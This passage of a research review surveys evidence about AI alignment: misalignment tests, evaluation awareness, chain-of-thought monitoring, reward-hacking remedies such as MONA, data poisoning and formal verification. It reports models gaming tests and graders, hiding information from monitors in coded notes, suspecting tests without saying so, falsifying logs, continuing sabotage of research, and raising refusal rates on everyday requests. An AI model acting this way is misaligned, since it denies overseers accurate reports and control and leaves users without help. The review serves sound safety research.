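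Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that this does not guarantee the same result in all situations, and that their auditing cannot rule out scenarios in which the model would choose catastrophic action. Their results are evidence of low misalignment rates on tests unlike the training data. That is more than most safety training has achieved, but well short of a worst-case requirement.

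### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI has found similar generalisation with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training with conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility. They compared it with a model that had received the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, some public and some internal to OpenAI, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

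Two further experiments help explain the gain. A model whose special training covered only health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including ones for deception and for cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers kept all the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked. The data alone did not produce the gain; the researchers also had to choose what to reward, as the set-up claim says.

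Corrigibility improved but was still not strong. The score rose from 0.264 to 0.468 out of 1 on held-out conversations that tested openness to correction and shutdown. Those conversations were of the same kind as the training data, so the gain is not itself evidence of generalisation. Jagadeesh and colleagues also scored a range of released models and list corrigibility among the remaining weaknesses of recent ones. The gain from training was about as large on conversations that neither model refused, so refusals explain little of it. However, training also raised the refusal rate on everyday requests from 1.5% to 2.7%.

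### When later training rewards the opposite

In both companies' experiments, most of the training encouraged roughly the intended behavior. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens when later rewards contradict what a model was taught. They used synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a constitution of five rules, including to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

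One reward encouraged models to answer harmful requests disguised in a particular way. After 60 training steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of these requests, and the models with a constitution did so for 60%. By 120 steps, the rates were about equal. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65%. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the resistance did not come specifically from that rule.

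The other reward came from programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The models with a constitution learned to cheat there too, although they kept some of their restraint on written tasks that did not resemble the programming ones. Before this opposing training, the constitution had not helped on the agentic misalignment test. Two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often.

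Giving reasons for the rules made little difference here, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Khursheed and colleagues used a much smaller model, and the reasons they gave for the rules were rather artificial. For example, one constitution based its rule against harm on America's interest in having the world trust its AI. Kutasov and colleagues also never claimed that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

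The trained rules did change how the models misbehaved. In 92% of their harmful answers to disguised requests, the models with a constitution first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was small, compared with 34% for the original model. Learning a rule had made them better at arguing around it. This is a poor sign for trained acceptance of correction, which must survive years of further training. A developer who wants it to last therefore has to control the rewards used in later training as well.

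### Whether the models knew they were being tested

All of these results come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. This evaluation awareness could make a model more compliant than it would otherwise be, because it suspects an examiner, or less compliant, because it treats a shutdown warning as part of a puzzle. The DeepMind team found signs of the second effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often reasoned that the shutdown message might be a trick and that the real challenge might be to finish the maths anyway.

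Biyani and colleagues tried to measure how obvious their tests were by asking two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, and 0.79 for the real developer sessions in SWE-chat. Transcripts of ordinary use from another collection scored 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked no more artificial to these judges than real use did. But the same SWE-chat sessions scored only 0.43 before the shutdown exchange, so the exchange, which every shutdown test must include, made them look much more like tests. The scores also come from outside judges, and the model under test may have noticed more or less than they did.

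Jagadeesh and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because 16 of their 53 evaluations used data from real users. The model with trait training did better on 14 of those 16, so it probably had not merely learned to perform on artificial tests. However, its average gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, while the figures imply about 11.5 points on the other 37. Those 37 may have left more room for improvement, or part of the gain may depend on the model recognising a test.

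Real data will probably help least with resistance to shutdown, because few ordinary conversations include an attempt to switch off an agent that has a strong reason to keep running. Researchers have to stage that situation, and if a capable model notices the staging, the limit Santos-Grueiro proved for behavioural tests applies.

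## What can a training process hide from tests of the finished model?

A model that always stops when told can have the same test record as one that stops only when the situation looks like a test. Santos-Grueiro's proof that behavioural tests cannot tell such models apart begins with a hypothesis θ, which specifies how a model behaves in every possible situation. It gives a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability of action *a* given the interaction so far, *h*, and any other clue *z* about the model's circumstances. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under a set of tests if

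P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for all data D that the tests could produce

The argument has three main premises:

- The tests are finite, so they cover only some of the possible interactions.
- The clue *z* carries some information about whether a test is under way, and the model can act on it.
- The testers observe only what the model does, and nothing of its weights, internal activity or training.

A sufficiently flexible network can represent both a model that complies everywhere and one that complies in tests but misbehaves elsewhere. Good test results show only that a model complies under test conditions, so they can't distinguish between the two. The second model is easier to catch if it relies on an unreliable clue to tell tests from real use, because it will sometimes misbehave in a test by mistake, unless it misbehaves only when the clue is unmistakable.

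Santos-Grueiro built a harmless example using ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but not when the prompt conveyed the same thing indirectly. The example proves that such models can exist, but not that normal training often produces them. The theorem does not require any intent to deceive, and it applies equally to a model that has merely overfitted to the style of its tests.

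### Which premise can testers weaken?

Running more tests leaves all three premises in place. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that harder and more varied tests widen the search for failures without removing the clue that distinguishes a test from real use. Realistic tests target the second premise. If nothing distinguished a test from real use, behaviour in tests would be a fair sample of behaviour in use, and the rule of three would apply again. Tests would still miss rare failures, but only because the sample was too small to include them.

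The same paper proves that the information a model has about its situation limits how far its behaviour in tests and in use can differ. A standard inequality gives a simple version. Suppose tests and real use are equally likely, losses lie between 0 and *M*, and the internal state that determines the model's behaviour carries *I* bits of information about which one is happening. Then

difference in average loss ≤ M · √(1.39 · I)

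If *I* is a hundredth of a bit, the difference can be up to 12% of *M*. *I* must be below a trillionth of a bit to guarantee that the failure rate in use exceeds the rate in tests by at most one in a million. Small clues therefore matter a great deal when failures are catastrophic.

Santos-Grueiro also tried to train the network to remove information about whether an input comes from a test. A probe learns to detect this information in one layer, while training adjusts the network to make the probe fail. In staged examples of flattery, triggered insecure code and leaks of private data, this reduced the bad behaviour with no measurable loss of usefulness. In the insecure-code case, however, the behaviour improved even though the probe could still detect tests, and in some runs the bad behaviour came back as training pushed harder against the probe. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method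 makes such behaviour harder to learn but cannot guarantee its removal.

Developers increasingly use language models as auditors, but these often produce unrealistic scenarios. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to train a better auditor. Their first two reward schemes taught it to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. In a third scheme, a judge compared pairs of investigations. This scheme did not reward realism separately, but it raised the auditor's realism score from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the 13.1 of Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model.

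The third premise fails if testers can look inside the model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers did so with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected organisations in April 2026. In about 29% of transcripts, they found signs that the model suspected a test but didn't say so in its writing. This gives testers reason to trust those transcripts less, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had suspected nothing.

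### Signs that disappear during training

Testers can also learn from versions of the model saved partway through training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined a stage of training for OpenAI's o3 in which the tasks were meant to raise the model's abilities and none concerned alignment. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test still rose from 2% to 20.6%.

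One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests tempts the model to falsify a log. Late in the abilities stage of training, the model reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released version, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the later training taught the model to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing about the grader. A tester with access only to the released model would see two low figures and have little reason to investigate what caused them.

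The figures for reasoning about tests, graders and oversight come from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring this text a valuable but possibly fragile opportunity for oversight, and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it. A mistake in training can damage this opportunity without leaving an obvious sign in the finished model.

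Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward signal in about 8% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error occurred in training on using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A different error had earlier exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

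Suppose a grader reads a model's reasoning along with its answer and deducts points when the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can recover those points by not cheating or by not writing the plan down, and the reward is the same either way. If it learns to leave out the plan, reading its reasoning later provides weaker evidence about whether it is cheating. For example, if a cheating model writes down its plan 90% of the time and an honest one never writes such a plan, a transcript without one divides the odds of cheating by ten. If training has cut the 90% to 30%, the same transcript reduces the odds by less than a third. Ordinary transcripts of the finished model don't show which figure is right.

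### Auditing the process instead

It is much easier to find this fault in the training process than to find its effects in the model. An auditor can pick *n* episodes at random and read exactly what the grader received. If the fault affects a fraction *f* of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 100 samples, that gives:

- For a fault in 8% of episodes: 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%
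- For a fault in 0.01% of episodes: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%

A few hours of reading would almost certainly have caught the larger error, if the reader knew the reasoning should not have been there. Having a 95% chance of catching the smaller one takes about 30,000 samples.

Random sampling across all of training is a poor way to find a rare fault concentrated in one place. If the 0.01% fault occurred only in the last 1% of training, it would affect 1% of the episodes there, and 100 samples from that part would find it 63% of the time. Developers can also inspect at least one episode from every training environment. Better still, they can automatically replace the reasoning in an episode, keep everything else the same, and check whether the reward changes.

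A more direct solution is a program that deletes the reasoning before it passes an episode to the grader. Like the robot's speed limiter, this is a designed property, because anyone can confirm it by reading the code. Deleting the reasoning does not remove all pressure on it, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns not to mention cheating in its answers may also stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

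People disagree about whether the accidental exposure changed Mythos Preview. Some argue that it didn't, because rewards in the affected areas depended on whether the model completed the task, so its reasoning made no difference to the score. Others reply that a grader may also have had instructions to enforce general standards of behaviour, and that even one that judged only completion might mark down an openly stated plan to cheat. Some critics believe that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but suspect that this comes mainly from training on answers rather than from the exposure.

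The available test results do not show what effect the faulty training had. In one test, Anthropic had models take over partway through an attempt to compromise research. Mythos Preview continued the attempt in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. When it did continue, its actions were also much more likely to depart from its written reasoning. But all three models had been through the faulty training, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. That would take two training runs that differed only in whether they included the fault.

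Anthropic concluded that the model has no unknown propensities that would increase the risk, and argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrusted AI, has questioned how reliable such assessments are. Anthropic's conclusion did not depend heavily on the chain of thought, which limits how much the error weakens it. The error matters more for developers that do depend on the chain of thought, such as OpenAI, which describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases.

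Monitoring may become harder even if nobody makes a mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. Both are imperfect measures, but they suggest that models become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend in the institute's own pre-release testing.

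Further training may restore some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The stage uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. Although this remedy is learned, a developer must still know that something needs repair.

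### Taking away the reason to cheat

The choice of training method can also make a kind of misbehaviour less likely from the start. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the early action for everything that follows from it. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of it:

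- Ordinary training: immediate reward + expected later rewards
- MONA: immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give it without observing what the action led to.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Valid tests earn 1 point, and passing them earns another. The program always passes trivial tests but passes thorough ones only 60% of the time. Ordinary training credits the first step with both points, which average 2 for trivial tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the later point doesn't count towards the first step. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.5 for approval and trivial ones 0.1, the totals are 1.5 and 1.1, and the model learns to write thorough tests. The overseer only has to prefer the tests that look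 more useful, even if it doesn't catch the model cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, training ten models with each method. Models trained the ordinary way scored high on the tests they wrote for themselves and low on good tests that the researchers had held back. Models trained with MONA scored lower than these on their own tests but much higher on the held-back tests.

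In another experiment, a model reviewed loan applications in which nationality predicted how the loan would perform, while a monitor checked its notes for mentions of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its notes in coded form and use it in the final decision. In a third experiment, an agent in a grid world learned to obstruct a camera so that it could score twice with its blocks. MONA prevented both hacks.

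Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to choose actions that control its later situations or rewards. Hudson's corrigible agents give no weight to later rewards for a related reason. The theorem describes what training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues state that it does not guarantee how the trained model will behave. A model might have picked up a tendency to plan multi-step hacks from another source, such as a "character" that its developers gave it. MONA also does not prevent single-step cheating, such as telling users what they want to hear, and it leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer. If the approval depends on real outcomes, multi-step hacks can return.

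The method also limits performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA training would not have rewarded such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for existing systems, whose risks they considered limited. They intended it for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

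GRAFT, a method from October 2026, still uses a monitor to detect cheating during training but does not penalise the cheating (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*). It confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, then deletes those weights after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could also remove kinds of cheating that the monitor missed.

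A MONA model and an ordinarily trained one could get the same results on the same tests. The difference in what each had an incentive to learn would appear only in the training code. Both methods support the set-up claim. They are also relevant to the evidence claim, because a reviewer who reads the code learns something that finite tests may not reveal.

### Harmful data that looks harmless

Reading the training data is less informative than reading the code. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., Anthropic, October 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) found that mixing clean data with poisoned data can make the result worse in small models.

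Tests of the resulting model may not reveal the problem either. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes models that appear almost entirely aligned in standard tests but misbehave in contexts like those where they learned the misbehaviour. Evaluators who do not know the context have little reason to test it. With a record of where the data came from, they would at least know where to start.

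### Assessing a training run from outside

Outside assessors could examine the process directly. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) proposed audits of how developers design training as one of five kinds of audit. Apollo is an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model hides from its developers. More recent proposals for training-run assessments divide the work by how much access it needs:

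- Checkpoint tests: assessors test versions of the model saved during training.
- Data inspections: they examine the training examples, tasks, rewards and recorded attempts.
- Process reviews: they read a log of the problems that developers noticed and what they did about them.

A log of the training process matters because developers react to test results. Suppose one model in ten has a certain fault, and a test misses the fault 5% of the time but never raises a false alarm. A model that passes the first time has about a 0.6% chance of having the fault. Suppose instead that a model fails at first, and its developer keeps trying fixes until it passes. If each fix has a 10% chance of removing the fault and a 5% chance of merely hiding it from the test, the model that finally passes has about a 33% chance of still having the fault. Both models have the same final test result, so a reviewer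 needs the log to tell them apart.

Such assessments can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. The main obstacle is access, because developers guard their training methods closely and an assessor who has learned a valuable trick can't unlearn it. One suggestion is to begin with old training runs, or with the data between two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently. The benefit depends on warning signs being easier to see midway through training than at the end. That was true of o3's reasoning about graders, but nobody has yet observed a model becoming a competent schemer, so assessors do not know exactly what to look for.

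### Testing the recipe in many worlds

In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes testing a training process by running it in many simulated worlds, each with its own training data and inhabitants. Developers would run the same training program in each world, release the resulting model there and let events play out, which nobody can do safely in the real world. A short program would then check whether the outcome counts as a failure, which could mean anything from unfair treatment to an AI takeover.

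If developers draw the worlds at random from some distribution and see no failures, they can bound the chance of failure in another world from the same distribution. By the rule of three, 300 worlds without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1%. But this takes 300 complete training runs, and each world has to be rich enough to train a capable model. The bound applies to reality only if reality is a plausible draw from the distribution, and no statistical test of the simulations can establish that. Kalai argues that a broad range of worlds is still safer than one detailed simulation that might be wrong.

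A model trained inside a simulated world should also find it harder to tell that the whole world is a test, because it has no outside world for comparison. As of April 2025, Kalai had presented the proposal only in a talk, and efficiency was among the open problems.

### Measuring what training selects

A third line of work tries to measure which traits a training run makes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to help developers correct the cause of a bad trait instead of suppressing its symptoms. The researchers tested it on several models and reinforcement-learning set-ups.

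*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *z* measure a trait in each of a model's attempts, let *w* be the weight that training gives the attempt, and let w̄ be the average weight. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w · Δz] / w̄

The first term measures selection and is positive when attempts with the trait get more reward. The second term accounts for any change Δz in the trait as training passes it on.

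Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of attempts. It succeeds in 75% of those and in 50% of the others, so its overall success rate is 55%. If training copies attempts in proportion to their success and nothing else changes, the share of attempts in which the model thinks about its grader rises from 20% to 0.15/0.55, or about 27%, after one round. Nobody rewarded thinking about the grader, but it spread because it was correlated with success, whether or not it caused that success.

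The paper tests the equation by tracking features of a model's internal activity while the model learns school mathematics. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers was a good guide to whether training strengthened or weakened it, though the size and timing of the change varied. Such methods can warn developers before a trait becomes common, but only if someone has named the trait and can measure it reliably. They can therefore miss a trait that nobody has thought of or that the model conceals from the measurement.

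Researchers want to track traits such as reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader will reward. In July 2026 Apollo Research reported that production reinforcement learning increases this tendency. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated Apollo's experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. An outsider could run this experiment because Olmo's developers had published versions of the model from before and after its reinforcement learning.

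## What can be proved about a learned system, and what does the proof leave out?

Tests and training records give partial evidence about a model, whereas a proof can cover every input in a set at once. A formal guarantee has this form:

for every x in S, the output f(x) meets requirement P, provided that assumptions A hold

For the delivery robot, S might be all possible sensor readings, and P might be a speed command of at most 1.5 metres per second. A would include the assumption that the robot's chip runs the network correctly.

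Tests alone cannot prove such a statement unless they cover all of S. This is possible in a grid world with a hundred cells, but a network that takes five 32-bit numbers has about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs. A trillion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered less than a billionth of a billionth of them. Testers could fill the gaps between tested points only if they knew how fast the output can change, which they would have to learn from the network's structure.

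It is possible to prove properties of a learned system. When training ends, the weights are fixed numbers and the network is an explicit formula, very long but made of simple pieces. A proof about the formula works the same way whether a person or an algorithm chose the numbers. Training can therefore produce a property that a verifier (a procedure that checks whether a system meets its specification) then proves, so formal guarantees do not support the claim that such properties cannot be learned.

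### Bounding each layer

Many networks are built from a simple function called relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take the tiny network y = relu(x) + relu(−x), with x between −1 and 1. A verifier can work forward one layer at a time:

1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. Both relu(x) and relu(−x) therefore lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

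y never exceeds 1, because one of the two terms is always zero. Bounding the terms separately ignores this connection, so it gives an over-approximation, which is safe because it always contains the true range. These bounds are enough to prove that y stays below 3. They cannot prove that y stays below 1.5, even though it does, so the verifier raises a false alarm if that is the requirement. If the limit is 0.8, the network breaks it, and the verifier can confirm this by finding an input such as x = 1.

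Verifiers have two main ways to reduce false alarms. The one that needs less computation keeps each bound as a straight line in x instead of a single number. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these lines, x cancels and the upper bound on relu(x) + relu(−x) is exactly 1.

The other way is to split the problem into cases. If x is positive, the second term is zero and y equals x, and if x is negative, the first term is zero and y equals −x. Each case gives a range of 0 to 1. Exact methods keep splitting until no uncertainty remains, but each relu whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. With 300 such relus, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this exponential growth as the limiting factor.

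### From aircraft advisories to image classifiers

*Reluplex* (2017) presented an exact solver that delays these splits as long as possible. Its test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The solver could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but the 45 ACAS Xu networks have only 300 neurons each. Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

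An annual competition now includes the same checks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per check. They proved 139 properties and found violations of the other 47. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in the previous competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The best programs combine straight-line bounds with splitting and run on graphics chips. Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote the second-place program over two months.

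The overall winner's results show what kinds of property are within reach:

| Network | Parameters | Set of inputs | Proved | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories | 13,000 | Ranges of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within fixed limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around rephrasings of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
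| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to one photograph | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Tiny changes to one photograph | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 values in an image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved every problem on the largest of these networks but only three fifths of the problems on transformers about 1,800 times smaller. Those transformers were deliberately made shallow and narrow so that they would be easier to verify. The 72-billion-parameter language model in Wu and Wei's probe study is also a transformer, and it is about a million times larger than the ones in this test.

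Most of the image results are also local. They show that small changes to a given photograph cannot change the network's answer, but they don't cover photographs that weren't checked. The control certificates cover the whole state space, but only for state spaces with two to six dimensions.

Developers can make proofs easier by training for them. Adversarial training searches for the worst change to an input but may miss it, so certified training adds layer-by-layer bounds that never understate that change's effect. At present, this greatly reduces accuracy. On CIFAR10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255, one such network classified 84% of ordinary photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove its answer robust for 66%. At 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Bartoldson and colleagues measured their 74% by attacking their network, so it is not a proven figure.

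### Gaps between the proof and the machine

The verifier can be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a violation without a valid example. The winner did so once, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden violations. An incorrect verdict of "proved" is usually detected only if another program finds a counterexample. One program reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. We cannot tell from that benchmark whether those proofs are sound, because its designers had removed the photographs for which they could find a successful attack. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each program to output a proof that others can check.

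Computer arithmetic causes a smaller gap. Many verifiers use exact real numbers in their calculations, while the chip rounds every result. A property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof can therefore fail in the running program, and whether it fails can depend on the order in which the software adds numbers.

The proofs for the sentence classifiers leave out more. One classifier was trained to recognize messages that ask whether the user is talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. If the language model maps an unusual wording to a point outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to that wording.

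### World model, specification and verifier

All of these proofs relate a network's inputs to its outputs. For example, a proven limit on the robot's speed command holds whatever happens on the pavement. Proving that the robot never knocks anyone over also requires a description of how the world responds to its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore define guaranteed safe AI by three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically what would follow from the system's outputs; a specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in that world model or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

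They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 4: formal logic with learned components for some human concepts | Everything people might want, in every context |
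| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for failures | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof people can read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, testers who stop after a finite time know how much of the system's behaviour they have not checked. Ordinary testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures, fall below level 8.

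Suppose the robot's world model contains three assumptions: the robot starts braking within 0.2 seconds, it then slows by at least 1 metre per second every second, and pedestrians move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The specification forbids the robot to be moving when it touches someone. From its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 1.7 seconds and 1.4 metres to stop, and a pedestrian can cover 3.4 metres in that time. A robot that starts braking whenever somebody comes within 4.9 metres therefore meets the specification. The proof doesn't require predicting a pedestrian's path, because it covers every path the assumptions allow. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly, and they recommend treating it this way.

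Caution also has a drawback in this example, because a robot that stops for anyone within 4.9 metres will make few deliveries on a busy street. If ice halves the robot's braking, the safe distance rises to about 9 metres. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer applies to the street because it assumes stronger braking.

### The argument that only proof will do

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further than Dalrymple's group, to which both belong. They want powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would run the code only after checking the proof. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. They expect that the deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Networks would discover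 useful methods, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because the advantage of neural networks lies in learning methods rather than running them.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. They start with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be derived from those axioms. Because computers also have a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way.

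For a finite machine and an exact specification, the first step is right, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But that proof could be far too long for anyone to write down, so the lack of a known proof does not show that a violation exists. A violation can also exist without anyone being able to find it, like an input that produces a chosen SHA-256 output, and much of computer security depends on such searches being hard. The argument is more persuasive if attackers become much better at searching than defenders, as Tegmark and Omohundro fear, but even then it applies only to systems that somebody has described completely.

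### Writing down harm

Critics object that nobody can define harm precisely enough, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this objection. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't solve the problem either, because most kinds of data fit many different accounts of what people want, however much data there is.

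Advocates of formal proofs argue that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. This is only partly convincing, because a proof covers only what the specification contains. It leaves out concepts that nobody can define, which a model may still learn from examples. The specification could use learned components to represent these human concepts, but the guarantee would then be only as good as those components.

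Many useful specifications are narrow and easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser must not produce any sequence on a given list. Engineers can also specify the whole system when they can't specify a part. Nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anything" is fairly clear. Engineers can state that a program never leaks its own data, but they would find it much harder to state that none of its innocent-looking messages will trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server.

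### When the world differs from the model

A second objection is that proofs apply to symbols, which the physical world may not match. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified part of the computer that guided the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered the logic of the design, but not the landing itself or the chance of a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounted for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

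Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple's group proposes, among other applications, an AI that accepts a DNA sequence only if it can verify that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Critics reply that such a proof would require simulating a new virus's effects on the human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, chosen for its simplicity, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Missing data would be a problem even with perfect equations. A map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain at the same detail would need more than a billion.

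A buyer also has to know that the physical machine matches the design in the proof. That requires inspecting the machine, which someone using a chatbot over the internet can't do.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

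(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a billion, the guarantee over a million steps is at least 99.9%. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is only 37%. The formula shows how good the model has to be, but the value of ε must come from evidence about the world, so the problems of testing for rare failures still apply.

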